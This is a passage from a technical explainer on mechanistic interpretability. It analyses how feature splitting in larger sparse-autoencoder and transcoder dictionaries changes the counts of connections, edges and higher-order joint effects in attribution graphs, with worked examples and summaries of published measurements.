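The number of edges doesn't necessarily multiply when split features inherit every connection. In the last example, both "theorem" features could have a constant of −1.5. On algebra text, the "algebra" feature contributes 2 to the first and 1 to the second, so the first would have an activation of 0.5 and the second would be inactive. Only one of the four connections would then produce an edge.

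Connections that never become edges seem to be common. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens for cases where these features were active together with the features they connect to. Even among positive connections beyond the 99.9999th percentile in size, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Their sample could have missed rare tokens, and the experiment doesn't link the unused connections to splitting in particular.

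The number of edges after a split depends mainly on whether the child features are active together. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, periods and commas. At most one of these is active on a given token. If the target's children are also mutually exclusive, one edge still becomes only one edge, however many connections the dictionary has gained. The same holds for longer prompts. If a prompt has two commas and a period, the small dictionary's punctuation feature is active at three positions, and the large dictionary has one child active at each of them.

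A split can even reduce the number of edges on a given input. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) describes a toy case with two on-or-off properties. One dictionary has a feature for each property. Another has three features that are never active together, one for each property alone and one for the two combined. If every feature connects to the same later feature, the second dictionary has three connections and the first has two. But on an input with both properties, the second dictionary has only one edge, while the first has two.

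In the opposite case, the children are active together and share the old contribution. In an attribution graph, a feature's activation before its threshold applies is the sum of its incoming edges. If two children together supply the 2.8 that the mathematics feature contributed to "say theorem", their edges could be 1.4 and 1.4, or 2 and 0.8. If B has also split and each of its children requires the input that B used to receive, there are ab edges. Each target child then receives the full old contribution, divided among the source children.

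Ameisen and colleagues found a case that resembles feature splitting in a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". The prompt ends with the first letter of the acronym, N, and the model completes it with DAG. Three features were active on "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes two features for the token "red" that are active at once and contribute to the same prediction. Both examples illustrate shared edges, but neither study traced the features back to a single parent in a smaller dictionary, so it is unclear whether a split produced those edges.

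Theory allows both patterns. Dorrell's result rules out a sibling that is active only when another is, but two siblings could still be active together on most tokens, as long as each is sometimes active without the other.

L0 is more informative about the typical case. If every feature split into children that were all active together, L0 would grow as fast as the dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, it rose only slightly. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the total number of feature pairs grew about 16,000-fold, but the number of active pairs on a token with the average number of active features grew from 595 to 946. At least in those dictionaries, most children of a feature must be inactive when one of them is active.

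### A hundred features, each split four ways

For example, a dictionary might have 100 features, with 300 connections and 50 joint effects of order three. A larger dictionary might split each feature into four.

| | Before | Full inheritance | Matched inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Connections | 300 | 4,800 | 1,200 |
| Connections per feature | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Density | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0075 |
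| Joint effects of order three | 50 | 3,200 | 200 |

Density is the number of connections divided by the square of the number of features. Under full inheritance, density stays the same even though each feature has four times as many connections. Under matched inheritance, each feature has as many connections as before but density falls to a quarter, so the network can look much more sparsely connected in the larger dictionary.

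The last row follows from the same reasoning. If each of the k features in a joint effect has s children, there are sᵏ ways to choose one child of each feature. Under full inheritance, every choice gives a joint effect, so the count grows by a factor of sᵏ, which is 4³ = 64 in the example. Under matched inheritance, choosing a child of one feature determines the choice for all the others, so the factor is s, which is 4 in the example.

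Partial matching gives values in between. Suppose the children of two of the three features match one-to-one, and any child of the third can combine with any matched pair. There are then two free choices instead of three, so the factor is 4² = 16 and the 50 joint effects become 800. These figures exclude joint effects that a split creates where the smaller dictionary had none.

The number of edges on a token depends on which features are active together. Suppose six of the 300 connections have both ends active on some token, giving six edges. If only one of each feature's four children is active at a time, there are still six edges after the split. If all four children are active whenever their parent was, there are 6 × 16 = 96 edges, with an average strength of a quarter of the original. In either case, the large dictionary could have 4,800 connections.

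### When some features split more than others

Real features do not all split into the same number of children. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131,072 features. Narrower relatives may still have appeared alongside a matched feature, but the result makes a uniform split look unrealistic.

If feature i has sᵢ children, full inheritance turns a connection between features i and j into sᵢsⱼ connections. The new total is the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all the old connections, so it depends on which features split as well as how many new features there are.

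Suppose that 10 of the 100 features are hubs, meaning that they have far more connections than most features. Each hub splits into 31 features and the other 90 features don't split, so the larger dictionary again has 310 + 90 = 400 features.

| Old connections | Number | Each becomes | New connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two hubs | 20 | 31 × 31 = 961 | 19,220 |
| Between a hub and another feature | 100 | 31 | 3,100 |
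| Between two other features | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Total | 300 | | 22,500 |

The total is almost five times the 4,800 that an even split would give, and 85% of it comes from 20 of the old connections. The imbalance is worse for joint effects, since one joint effect among three hubs becomes 31³ = 29,791.

Uneven splitting raises the count above the total for an even split only if the features with many connections are also the ones that split most. If the 10 features had only an average share of the connections, we would expect about 3 connections between two of them, 54 between one of them and another feature, and 243 among the rest. After splitting, these become 2,883 + 1,674 + 243 = 4,800, the same total as for an even split. It is plausible that the features with many connections split most, since a broad feature is active in many contexts and so has more to split into and more to connect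 to. But this is a guess about dictionaries and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

Matched inheritance also needs a small adjustment, because children can't be matched one-to-one when a source has 31 and its target has one. If each child keeps at least one connection, the minimum number of connections is the larger of sᵢ and sⱼ. With this minimum, the hub example has 20 × 31 + 100 × 31 + 180 = 3,900 connections, compared with 1,200 for the even split.

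Some features in the larger dictionary are novel rather than children of old features. If 100 features become 200 and a third of those, 67, are novel, the remaining 133 give each old feature 1.33 children on average. If these children are spread evenly, full inheritance multiplies the 300 connections by 1.33² = 1.78, to about 533, whereas splitting every feature in two would give 1,200. The novel features will also have connections, but the splitting rules don't predict how many.

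A parent feature may also reappear as the dictionary grows, as the "begins with a" feature did. In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, Peng and colleagues recovered the features at every level best with dictionaries of size 65,536 or 131,072. If "mathematics" returns with the direction m, and the narrow features need to carry only u and v, then only "mathematics" connects to "say theorem". One connection would have become two and then one again, so the number of connections need not rise each time the dictionary grows.

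### New pairs among the siblings

Splitting a feature into *a* children also creates *a*(*a* − 1)/2 pairs of siblings, which have no counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Four children make six pairs, so the 100-feature example gains 600. These are a small part of the total, because the 4,950 original pairs become 16 × 4,950 = 79,200 pairs of children with different parents, for 79,800 pairs in all. Sibling pairs are less negligible for a heavily split hub, since 31 children make 465 of them.

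Siblings in the same layer can't connect to one another, but in transcoders, related features can end up in different layers and feed one another, as the seven Copenhagen features did. If all 600 sibling pairs in the example were connected, full inheritance would give 5,400 connections instead of 4,800.

Sibling pairs without a connection can still affect a count. They may be active together and share a contribution, or jointly affect a later feature. A pair that is never active together adds no edges on any token, but it still has a row in a table of all possible pairs.

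### How a threshold can make the count fall

Suppose a study counts edges of at least 0.1, and one edge is 0.12. If its source feature splits into two children that are active together and contribute 0.06 each, neither new edge is counted. The count drops from one to zero, although the total contribution is still 0.12.

Splitting features multiplies the edges between them but can also weaken each edge, so the number above a fixed threshold can fall. For example, say a prompt has 300 edges above 0.1, and every source and target splits into four children that are active together. Each old edge becomes 16 new ones, each a quarter as strong if the shares are equal, so the new edges pass the threshold only if the old one was above 0.4. If 30 of the 300 were that strong, the new count is 30 × 16 = 480. If only 10 were, it is 160. The count falls whenever fewer than one in sixteen of the old edges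 were above four times the threshold.

Attribution graphs usually use a different rule, which keeps the strongest edges until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. The edge counts under the two rules can change in opposite directions. Suppose four edges have influences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.12 and 0.08, and the third splits into two edges of 0.06 each.

| Rule | Edges kept before the split | Edges kept after |
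|---|---|---|
| Keep every edge of at least 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Keep the strongest edges until they carry 90% of the total | 3 | 4 |

If all the edges split equally, their order doesn't change, so the number of edges kept under the second rule grows by the same factor as the total. Ameisen and colleagues use a rule of this kind, and so does *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence. But that paper first limits the graph to the 4,096 most influential feature nodes, so on a prompt that reaches this limit, additional children can only displace other nodes. Such details matter because pruning removes so much, typically reducing the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

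*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument about fixed thresholds in a study of how features act through attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, then turns the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Liu and Deng calculate such scores between every pair of features in a dictionary from the weights alone. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest targets receive more than 95% of its attention.

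By this test, 53.82% of the features for Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, but only 9.75% of those for Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma dictionaries have 16,384 features per layer and the Llama dictionaries 32,768. To show how splitting could contribute to the gap, Liu and Deng consider a vector x that plays some role in the computation. If one feature has x as its decoder vector, its score with a given key feature is S. Now let two features divide x between them:

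x = αx + (1 − α)x, with α between 0 and 1

Their scores are αS and (1 − α)S. Each score is smaller than S, so each is less likely to pass a fixed threshold, although the two features together do what the single feature did.

The effect on attention can be larger than α suggests, because the shares depend exponentially on the scores. If a query's score with one key is 5 higher than with each of 100 others, that key receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 100), or about 60% of the attention. If all the scores are halved, the advantage falls to 2.5 and the key receives only about 11%.

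This is hard to apply to Liu and Deng's own results because their measurements rescale each decoder vector to a standard size before computing the query and key, a step their derivation leaves out. Rescaling makes the vectors x and αx identical, so splitting a feature into shorter vectors with the same direction wouldn't lower the measured scores. Children that point in different directions could still have lower scores. For example, the "algebra" feature along (m + u)/1.41 retains only 71% of its parent's alignment with anything that responds to m alone. The conclusion therefore still holds for splits of this kind, which are closer to those researchers have found.

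It is unclear how much of the gap splitting explains. Liu and Deng offer it as a hypothesis, alongside dictionary size itself, stricter competition among more features, and the possibility that Llama's features act over longer distances. Size alone can't explain the gap. Doubling a dictionary without changing the number of specialists would halve the percentage, but the percentages correspond to about 8,800 specialists per layer in Gemma and 3,200 in Llama. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 25% doesn't close the gap either, since the figures are then 79.73% for Gemma and 28.83% for Llama. The comparison also involves two different models, so it can't isolate the effect of dictionary size. That would require applying the same test to several dictionaries trained on one model.

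### Reading a growth exponent off a series of dictionaries

With such a series, one number can summarise how a count responds to dictionary size. If the count C is proportional to nᵖ, then p is the growth exponent. Two dictionaries are enough for an estimate:

p = log(C₂/C₁) / log(n₂/n₁)

In the 100-feature example, the dictionary grows by a factor of 4. Full inheritance multiplies the connections by 16, so p = log 16/log 4 = 2. Matched inheritance multiplies them by 4, so p = 1. For third-order joint effects, p is 3 under full inheritance and 1 under matched inheritance. With more than two dictionaries, p is the slope of a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the dictionary size.

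Researchers also use this method to study growing networks. *Graph Evolution* (Leskovec, Kleinberg and Faloutsos, 2008) applied it to a dozen datasets and found exponents between 1.08 and 1.68. An exponent of 1 means that the average number of links per node stays constant as the network grows, and an exponent of 2 means that each node links to a constant fraction of the others. The highest exponent was for citations among physics papers over 124 months, in which the average reference list grew longer as the field grew. These networks grew mostly by adding nodes, though, so an exponent above 1 does not by itself indicate splitting.

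*Kronecker Graphs* (2008) is closer to feature splitting because its networks grow by replacement. At each step, every node becomes a group of N₁ nodes, and every link becomes E₁ links between two groups, in a fixed pattern. The exponent relating links to nodes is log(E₁)/log(N₁) at every step. For features that split four ways, N₁ is 4, and E₁ is 16 under full inheritance or 4 under matched inheritance.

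An exponent between 1 and 2 means each connection passes to more than s but fewer than s² pairs of children. If half of the 16 possible pairs inherit each connection, the 300 connections become 2,400 and p is 1.5. The average feature then has 6 connections, up from 3. More generally, if each pair of children inherits a connection with probability q, the exponent is 2 − log(1/q)/log(s). Leskovec and colleagues derive an expression of the same form for a model of nested communities, in which the probability of a link falls by a constant factor with each level that separates two nodes.

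For joint effects of order k, the exponent runs from 1 to k and is roughly the number of those k features whose children can vary independently. The partly matched example, in which 50 joint effects become 800, has an exponent of 2. Comparing orders is a useful check because the exponent rises with the order under full inheritance but stays at 1 under matched inheritance. In *Clique Densification in Networks*, Pi, Burghardt and colleagues (2023) counted cliques, groups of nodes that are all linked to one another, in networks ranging from emails to Wikipedia interactions, and found a similar rise in the exponent with clique size. The parallel is only partial, because features can have a joint effect without being connected to one another.

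Different processes can produce the same exponent between two dictionaries, so telling them apart takes at least three dictionary sizes. Suppose that 100 of the 300 connections pass to all 16 pairs of children and the other 200 pass only to the 4 matching pairs. This gives 1,600 + 800 = 2,400 connections, the same total as when every connection passes to half the pairs. If the features split four ways again, and each new connection passes to child pairs the way its parent did, the mixed case gives 25,600 + 3,200 = 28,800 connections and the uniform case gives 19,200. The exponent for this second step is 1.79 in the mixed case but still 1.5 in the uniform case.

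A wider range of dictionary sizes also reduces the effect of errors on the estimated exponent. If one count is 20% too high, the exponent is off by 0.13 over a fourfold increase in size but by only 0.04 over a 64-fold increase.

The exponent can also be below 1. If siblings are never active together, the number of edges per token has an exponent of 0. A fixed threshold can also lower the exponent, even below 0. In the example with 300 edges above 0.1, the new counts of 480 and 160 correspond to exponents of 0.34 and −0.45, although without the threshold both sets of edges multiply by 16. A growth exponent therefore means little without the type of interaction and the threshold.

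The sparsity penalty also affects how the number of features grows with dictionary size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained dictionaries of increasing size on small networks with 64 hidden neurons. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. When the number of features in use has levelled off, plotting interaction counts against dictionary size gives a lower exponent than plotting them against features in use, so both exponents are worth reporting.

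## Can splitting change how many features an interaction involves?

Splitting can change how many features a joint effect involves. The rule that a joint effect of k features becomes up to sᵏ joint effects when each feature splits into s children assumes that each new effect still involves k features. But a split can turn the effect of a single feature into a joint effect of two, or a joint effect of two into one of three. A larger dictionary can also have one feature for a combination that a smaller dictionary describes with two, which lowers the number of features involved. The network can stay exactly the same in all these cases.

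### A threshold can turn one feature into a pair

Suppose feature A contributes 1 to a unit that outputs only the part of its input above 0.6. The output is 0.4 with A and 0 without it. There is no joint effect, because there is only one feature. A larger dictionary might split A into A₁ and A₂, which are always active together and contribute 0.5 each. Neither passes the threshold alone, so:

J = g(A₁ and A₂) − g(A₁) − g(A₂) + g(neither) = 0.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.4

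The whole effect of A is now a pairwise joint effect, and neither child has any effect by itself. Other ways of dividing A give other results:

| Contributions | Effects of single features | Pairwise joint effects | Three-way joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.4 | none |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.3 | none |
| Three of 0.333 | 0 each | 0.067 for each of three pairs | 0.2 |

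Each row adds up to 0.4, the output with everything present.

The joint effects appear because the unit's output is not proportional to its input. While A is one feature, it is either present or absent, so the unit never receives an input of 0.5. Splitting A makes that input possible, and the unit's nonlinear response then counts as a joint effect. A unit that passed on its input unchanged would produce no joint effect, however finely the dictionary divided A.

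The example also requires the children to be active together. If they are alternatives, like features for commas and question marks, each must contribute the full 1 on its own tokens, so each produces 0.4 alone and the order stays at one. Alternatives are probably more common in the GPT-2 dictionaries whose L0 barely rose as they grew, but the three "Digital" features in the acronym prompt were active together.

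### Splitting a feature that controls another

Suppose A and B are either on (1) or off (0), and an outcome is the product ab, so it occurs only when both are on. This is a pairwise joint effect of size 1. Now suppose A splits into two children and was on whenever at least one of them is on. Then a = a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂, where the last term corrects for counting A twice when both children are on. Substituting this into the product gives:

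ab = a₁b + a₂b − a₁a₂b

The split turns one pairwise effect into two pairwise effects and a three-way effect of −1. The three-way effect is negative because B and one child already produce the outcome, so the second child adds nothing.

If the children are never on together, a₁a₂ is always zero and the three-way term has no effect. A study of ordinary prompts would find only the two pairwise effects. To find the three-way effect, researchers would have to activate both children artificially, for example by steering (adding feature directions to the activations to change a model's behaviour). The highest order of interaction a study finds can therefore depend on how it tests the features as well as on the dictionary.

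Splits like these can turn one joint effect of order k into far more than sᵏ. Each new joint effect can involve any non-empty group of children from each parent, and a parent with s children has 2ˢ − 1 such groups, so the maximum is (2ˢ − 1)ᵏ. For 50 joint effects of order three and features that split four ways, the maximum is 50 × 15³ = 168,750, compared with 50 × 4³ = 3,200 under the sᵏ rule, and some of these effects could involve 12 features. The count could reach this maximum only if siblings were active together and the response were suitably nonlinear.

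### What stays fixed when players merge

Cooperative game theory has studied the reverse of splitting, in which several players merge into one. A game assigns a worth to every group of players, much as g assigns an outcome to every set of features. An interaction index measures the joint effect of each group, averaged over the possible sets of other players present. For a single player, the index is called the player's value.

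*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, 2006) identifies the conditions, or axioms, that single out particular indices. Several of the axioms concern partnerships, which are groups whose members change nothing until all of them are present. The two halves of A are a partnership because neither passes the threshold alone.

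The reduced-partnership-consistency axiom requires the interaction among the members of a partnership to equal the value of the single player formed by merging them. In the threshold example, merging changes the order of the effect from two to one, but its size stays at 0.4. Another axiom covers a partnership that adds the same amount whoever else is present. The interaction among its members must equal the partnership's worth, and any larger group that contains the partnership must have an interaction of zero. So if A acted independently of all other features, splitting it into such a partnership would not create joint effects between the full set of its children and anything else.

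The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices satisfy both axioms. The Shapley index gives equal weight to each possible number of other players, and the Banzhaf index gives equal weight to each possible set of them.

Many splits do not produce partnerships, though. When A divides into 0.7 and 0.3, the larger child has an effect of 0.1 alone, and the pairwise effect is 0.3 instead of 0.4. In the product example, either child can work with B without the other. Fujimoto and colleagues also use an axiom that applies to any two players, called 2-efficiency. It requires their separate values to add up to the value of the player they form by merging. The Banzhaf index satisfies it, but the Shapley index in general does not, as the product example shows:

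| | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A: 1/2; B: 1/2 | A₁: 1/6; A₂: 1/6; B: 2/3 |
| Banzhaf values | A: 1/2; B: 1/2 | A₁: 1/4; A₂: 1/4; B: 3/4 |

The children's Banzhaf values still add up to 1/2, whereas their Shapley values add up to only 1/3. Under both indices, however, B becomes more important even though only A has split, because a randomly chosen group is more likely to contain at least one of the two children than it was to contain A. The axiom therefore preserves the split feature's total, but not its importance relative to other features.

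### Measuring how much behaviour depends on joint effects

When Ma and colleagues removed subsets of a prompt's most active features, they measured joint effects with what they call the SAE Additivity Residual, or SAR. If S is the subset that remains out of K selected features, the activation vector becomes:

h(S) = h₀ + the sum of aᵢdᵢ over the features i in S

Here h₀ contains everything else in the activation vector, including anything the dictionary does not reconstruct. If S contains all K features, h(S) is the original vector. The outcome g(S) is a score for the model's behaviour when h(S) replaces the original vector, such as how much more likely the model makes the correct form of a verb than an incorrect one.

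The next step is to approximate g using only effects that involve at most r features. For r = 1, the approximation is a constant plus one number for each feature kept. For r = 2, it also has a number for each pair. The best approximation is the one with the smallest mean squared error over all subsets, which mathematicians call the projection of g onto functions of order r. Then:

SARᵣ = mean squared error of the best order-r approximation / variance of g

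A value of 0 means effects of order r or lower explain all the variation in behaviour, and a value of 0.05 means they leave 5% unexplained.

Ma and colleagues prove that this leftover share comes entirely from joint effects of higher order. If each feature is kept with probability p, independently of the others, and V is the variance of g, then:

SARᵣ = (1/V) × the sum of (p(1 − p))^|B| × J_B² over all sets B of more than r features

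|B| is the number of features in B, and J_B is their joint effect, averaged over which of the other features are kept. The term for each set is called its energy. The main experiments use p = 1/2, which makes all subsets equally likely. In that case, J_B is exactly the Banzhaf interaction index.

In the threshold example, SAR₁ is 0 before the split. There are only two subsets, with outputs of 0 and 0.4, and a constant plus one number fits both exactly. After the split there are four:

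| Halves kept | Output | Best first-order approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| A₁ only | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A₂ only | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The mean squared error is 0.01. The mean output is 0.1, so the variance is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.03, and SAR₁ = 0.01/0.03 = 1/3. The theorem gives the same result, because the energy of the pair is (1/4)² × 0.4² = 0.01. Splitting one feature has raised SAR₁ from 0 to 1/3. The effect is still 0.4, as the partnership axiom requires, but the formula gives a pair a weight of 1/16 and a single feature a weight of 1/4.

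More children can raise SAR₁ further. If A has s children and the unit responds only when all of them are present, SAR₁ = 1 − s/(2ˢ − 1), which is 0.57 for three children and 0.73 for four.

A split can lower a residual such as SAR₁ even as it raises the highest order of interaction present. In the product example, SAR₁ falls from 1/3 to 4/15 because B now explains more of the outcome by itself, while SAR₂ rises from 0 to 1/15 because there is now a three-way effect.

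The result also depends on the intervention. If researchers keep each half with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, SAR₁ in the threshold example is 1/7 instead of 1/3. If they keep p at 0.5 but remove only half of a feature's contribution, the possible inputs are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and SAR₁ falls to 1/33. In real models, Ma and colleagues found that removing half of each contribution also lowered SAR₁ in eight of the nine settings they tried.

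### Joint effects in trained dictionaries

The main experiments cover six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), making 18 settings. Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets of each prompt's 16 features, 256 to fit the approximations and 128 to test them.

The median SAR₁ was between about 1.5% and 8% in all 18 settings, so single-feature effects explained most of the variation. Adding pairs still helped in every setting, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the test subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996 on average. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms, the predictions were worse in all 18 settings, so the gain from pairs was not simply due to the extra terms.

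Pairs of features accounted for 87% of what single features missed (the first-order residual) for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, but only 28% for number comparisons in Gemma-3 4B.

The control with rotated directions is the closest these experiments come to changing the dictionary. Learned features had a lower median SAR₁ than rotated ones in all 18 settings, but the difference varied widely. In Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.024 for learned features and 0.141 for rotated ones on gendered pronouns, but 0.0646 and 0.0656 on number comparisons. The learned features seem to divide the activations in a way that makes their effects closer to additive. Rotation doesn't change the number of directions, as a split would, so these results don't show what splitting would do.

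A study of dictionary size would also have to compare dictionaries at the same layer. On a task where GPT-2 small copies a repeated name, SAR₁ fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. SAR₁ usually fell with depth for rotated directions too, so part of the decline seems to come from having fewer layers left to run.

Joint effects were much larger in a steering test. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of them. Single effects left about 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39%. The rank correlation for test combinations rose from 0.5874 to 0.7790 overall and from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry, but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law. Single effects may predict less here because a direction added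 in an early layer changes the input to later layers, and because accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does.

### Why these results don't isolate dictionary size

Ma and colleagues also compared six dictionaries for layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B. The text and tables don't give their sizes or a separate SAR₁ for each, so the comparison as reported isn't a direct test of size. The dictionaries come from Gemma Scope 2, an open collection with several sizes and sparsity levels, so differences among them could have more than one cause.

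The published correlations pool all six dictionaries. On prompts with a higher SAR₁, a first-order approximation more often predicted the wrong direction of change in behaviour, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 for the three behaviours tested. The corresponding correlations for reconstruction error were between −0.11 and −0.01. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, but this gives no reason to expect their features' effects to be closer to additive.

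SAR₁ also depends on the number of features selected. At the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, it generally rose as K increased:

| Behaviour | K = 6 | K = 12 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing numbers | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.087 |
| Identifying an indirect object | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Copying a name | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.032 |

In the steering test, the increase was larger, from 0.26 with 6 directions to 0.81 with 18, but less regular, with a dip in between.

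This makes it hard to compare dictionaries of different sizes with K fixed at 16. If the features in the larger dictionary have split into children that are active together, 16 of them may cover the same part of the activation vector as four or eight features in the smaller one. The siblings that aren't selected stay in h₀, so their joint effects aren't tested. A fairer comparison would select 16 features in the smaller dictionary and all their active children in the larger one. It would need many prompts, since SAR₁ typically varied by about 14% across five fresh samples of subsets for the same prompt.

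### Using pairs instead of narrower features

A joint effect involves fewer features in a larger dictionary when that dictionary has a single feature for a combination of them. For example, if a network responds in a particular way only to blue squares, the response is a joint effect of "blue" and "square" in a small dictionary but the effect of a single "blue square" feature in a larger one.

*PolySAE* instead uses products of feature activations in the decoder to reduce the need for features of this kind. To the usual sum of aᵢdᵢ, the decoder adds a direction for each pair, multiplied by aᵢaⱼ, and one for each triple, multiplied by aᵢaⱼaₖ. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each, so PolySAE builds all the pairwise directions from a small shared set, typically 64. The additions increase the number of parameters for GPT-2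 small by about 3%.

Two dictionaries of equal size can represent the same fact about the text with different numbers of features, and so at different orders. One might have a single feature for genetically modified organisms, while the other combines "genetic" with "mod". These interactions occur in the reconstruction of an activation vector, whereas those that SAR measures arise in the rest of the network.

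In one *PolySAE* dictionary for GPT-2 small, the 10,000 most active features form about 50 million pairs, and 292,361 of these had a non-negligible interaction. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the interacting pairs on how well they matched the concept that the two features would suggest together, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. The strength of an interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features were active together (correlation 0.06), so counting features that are active together would be a poor substitute for counting these interactions.

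These figures all come from a single dictionary size, and splitting could change them. The decoder also contains squares of single activations. If a feature with activation a splits into two that are active together, with a = a₁ + a₂, then a² becomes a₁² + 2a₁a₂ + a₂², so a term that involved one feature now includes a product of two features' activations.

*PolySAE* measured how well a single feature could identify labelled properties of a text, such as its topic or language, in dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 features. The scores for its dictionaries varied less with size than those for ordinary sparse autoencoders. This fits the idea that pairs of features can represent some of what narrower features would otherwise represent, but the scores don't measure how many pairs were in use at each size.

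### When context changes which features are active

Counting the features in an interaction is also hard if the features for a concept change with context. For example, adding "yellow" to "shovel" may turn off some of the features for "shovel" as well as adding some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. Typically, between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun alone became inactive on the same noun once it had adjectives, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

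A joint effect of "yellow" and "shovel" may therefore involve different features from those researchers would find by studying the two words separately. SAR avoids this problem by removing features from one fixed prompt, but its results apply to the features active on that prompt.

Absorption could explain some of the loss, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause. Many of their dictionaries were Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which are trained to keep general features alongside specific ones, and these showed much the same pattern as other types. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the types were mostly trained on different models. Some of the other dictionaries also allow only a fixed number of active features, so a new feature can become active only if another becomes inactive.

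Experiments with artificial data suggest that dictionary size affects whether two directions activate the same features together as they do separately. Bolik and colleagues tested this with activations made from known directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The match was poor when the dictionary had far fewer features than there were directions, and improved sharply as the two numbers became similar. With 5,000 directions, the match was reliable even in some dictionaries with fewer than 5,000 features.

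The match didn't always improve steadily as dictionaries grew. When the directions came from a real dictionary for Gemma 3 270M, the match could be good in very small dictionaries, worsened at around 200 features, and recovered in larger ones. The good match in very small dictionaries may be misleading, because a dictionary with so few features can give many different inputs the same active features.

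The real dictionaries, with about 16,000 to 262,000 features, lost features at every size tested. If the artificial data are a good guide, this could mean that even the largest dictionaries are too small. It could also mean that the network doesn't represent "yellow shovel" by adding "yellow" to "shovel". In that case, a larger dictionary would not make the active features add up.

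## What has been measured about feature graphs at different dictionary sizes?

Testing the rules for splitting on a real network requires graphs built from dictionaries of several sizes. Ameisen and colleagues trained a series of cross-layer transcoders, with 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But most of the trends they describe concern how well the transcoders and graphs explain the model, not how many nodes and edges the graphs contain.

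### Larger transcoders explain more of the model

In the 18-layer model, reconstruction error fell as the transcoder grew, while L0 stayed roughly the same. The largest transcoder had a normalized error of about 11.5%. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, both error and L0 fell, but L0 fell only because the researchers used a higher sparsity penalty for larger transcoders. The largest transcoder had an error of 21.7%.

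Features in larger transcoders scored better on two automated measures of interpretability, and larger transcoders were better substitutes for the model's MLPs. When the 10-million-feature transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half the test prompts, and smaller transcoders matched the model less often. The test used only prompts that the model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The number of training steps also grew almost in proportion to the number of features, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement comes from size alone.

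Ameisen and colleagues also scored the graphs. Each graph contains error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. An error node feeds other nodes but has no inputs, so an explanation traced back to one stops there. To compute the scores, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add to 1. For example, the output might receive 0.7 from feature F and 0.3 from an error node, while F receives 0.6 from a prompt token and 0.4 from another error node.

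- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.
- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output: (1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.7) = 0.66.

On a set of 260 prompts, increasing the number of features improved both scores, with large but diminishing returns, so features carried more of the influence and error nodes carried less. The scores don't measure how many features carried that influence. They add it up across features, so both can stay the same when a feature splits.

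Faithfulness, however, was slightly lower for the largest transcoders. The researchers measured it by changing a feature's activation and comparing the effects in the original model with those in the version that the graph describes, where transcoder features replace the MLPs and the attention patterns stay fixed. For the 10-million-feature transcoder, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8 one layer later, and the match worsened over further layers. With the largest transcoders, the effects matched slightly less well in direction, and errors in their size grew faster from layer to layer. A larger dictionary can therefore account for more of the model's activity without describing its mechanisms more accurately, and some of the extra edges in its graphs may not correspond to effects in the model.

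### Separating size from architecture

The type of transcoder also changes the graph. The table compares two types for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. The path length comes from the prompt about Copenhagen, and the scores from a prompt that ends "available via telephone".

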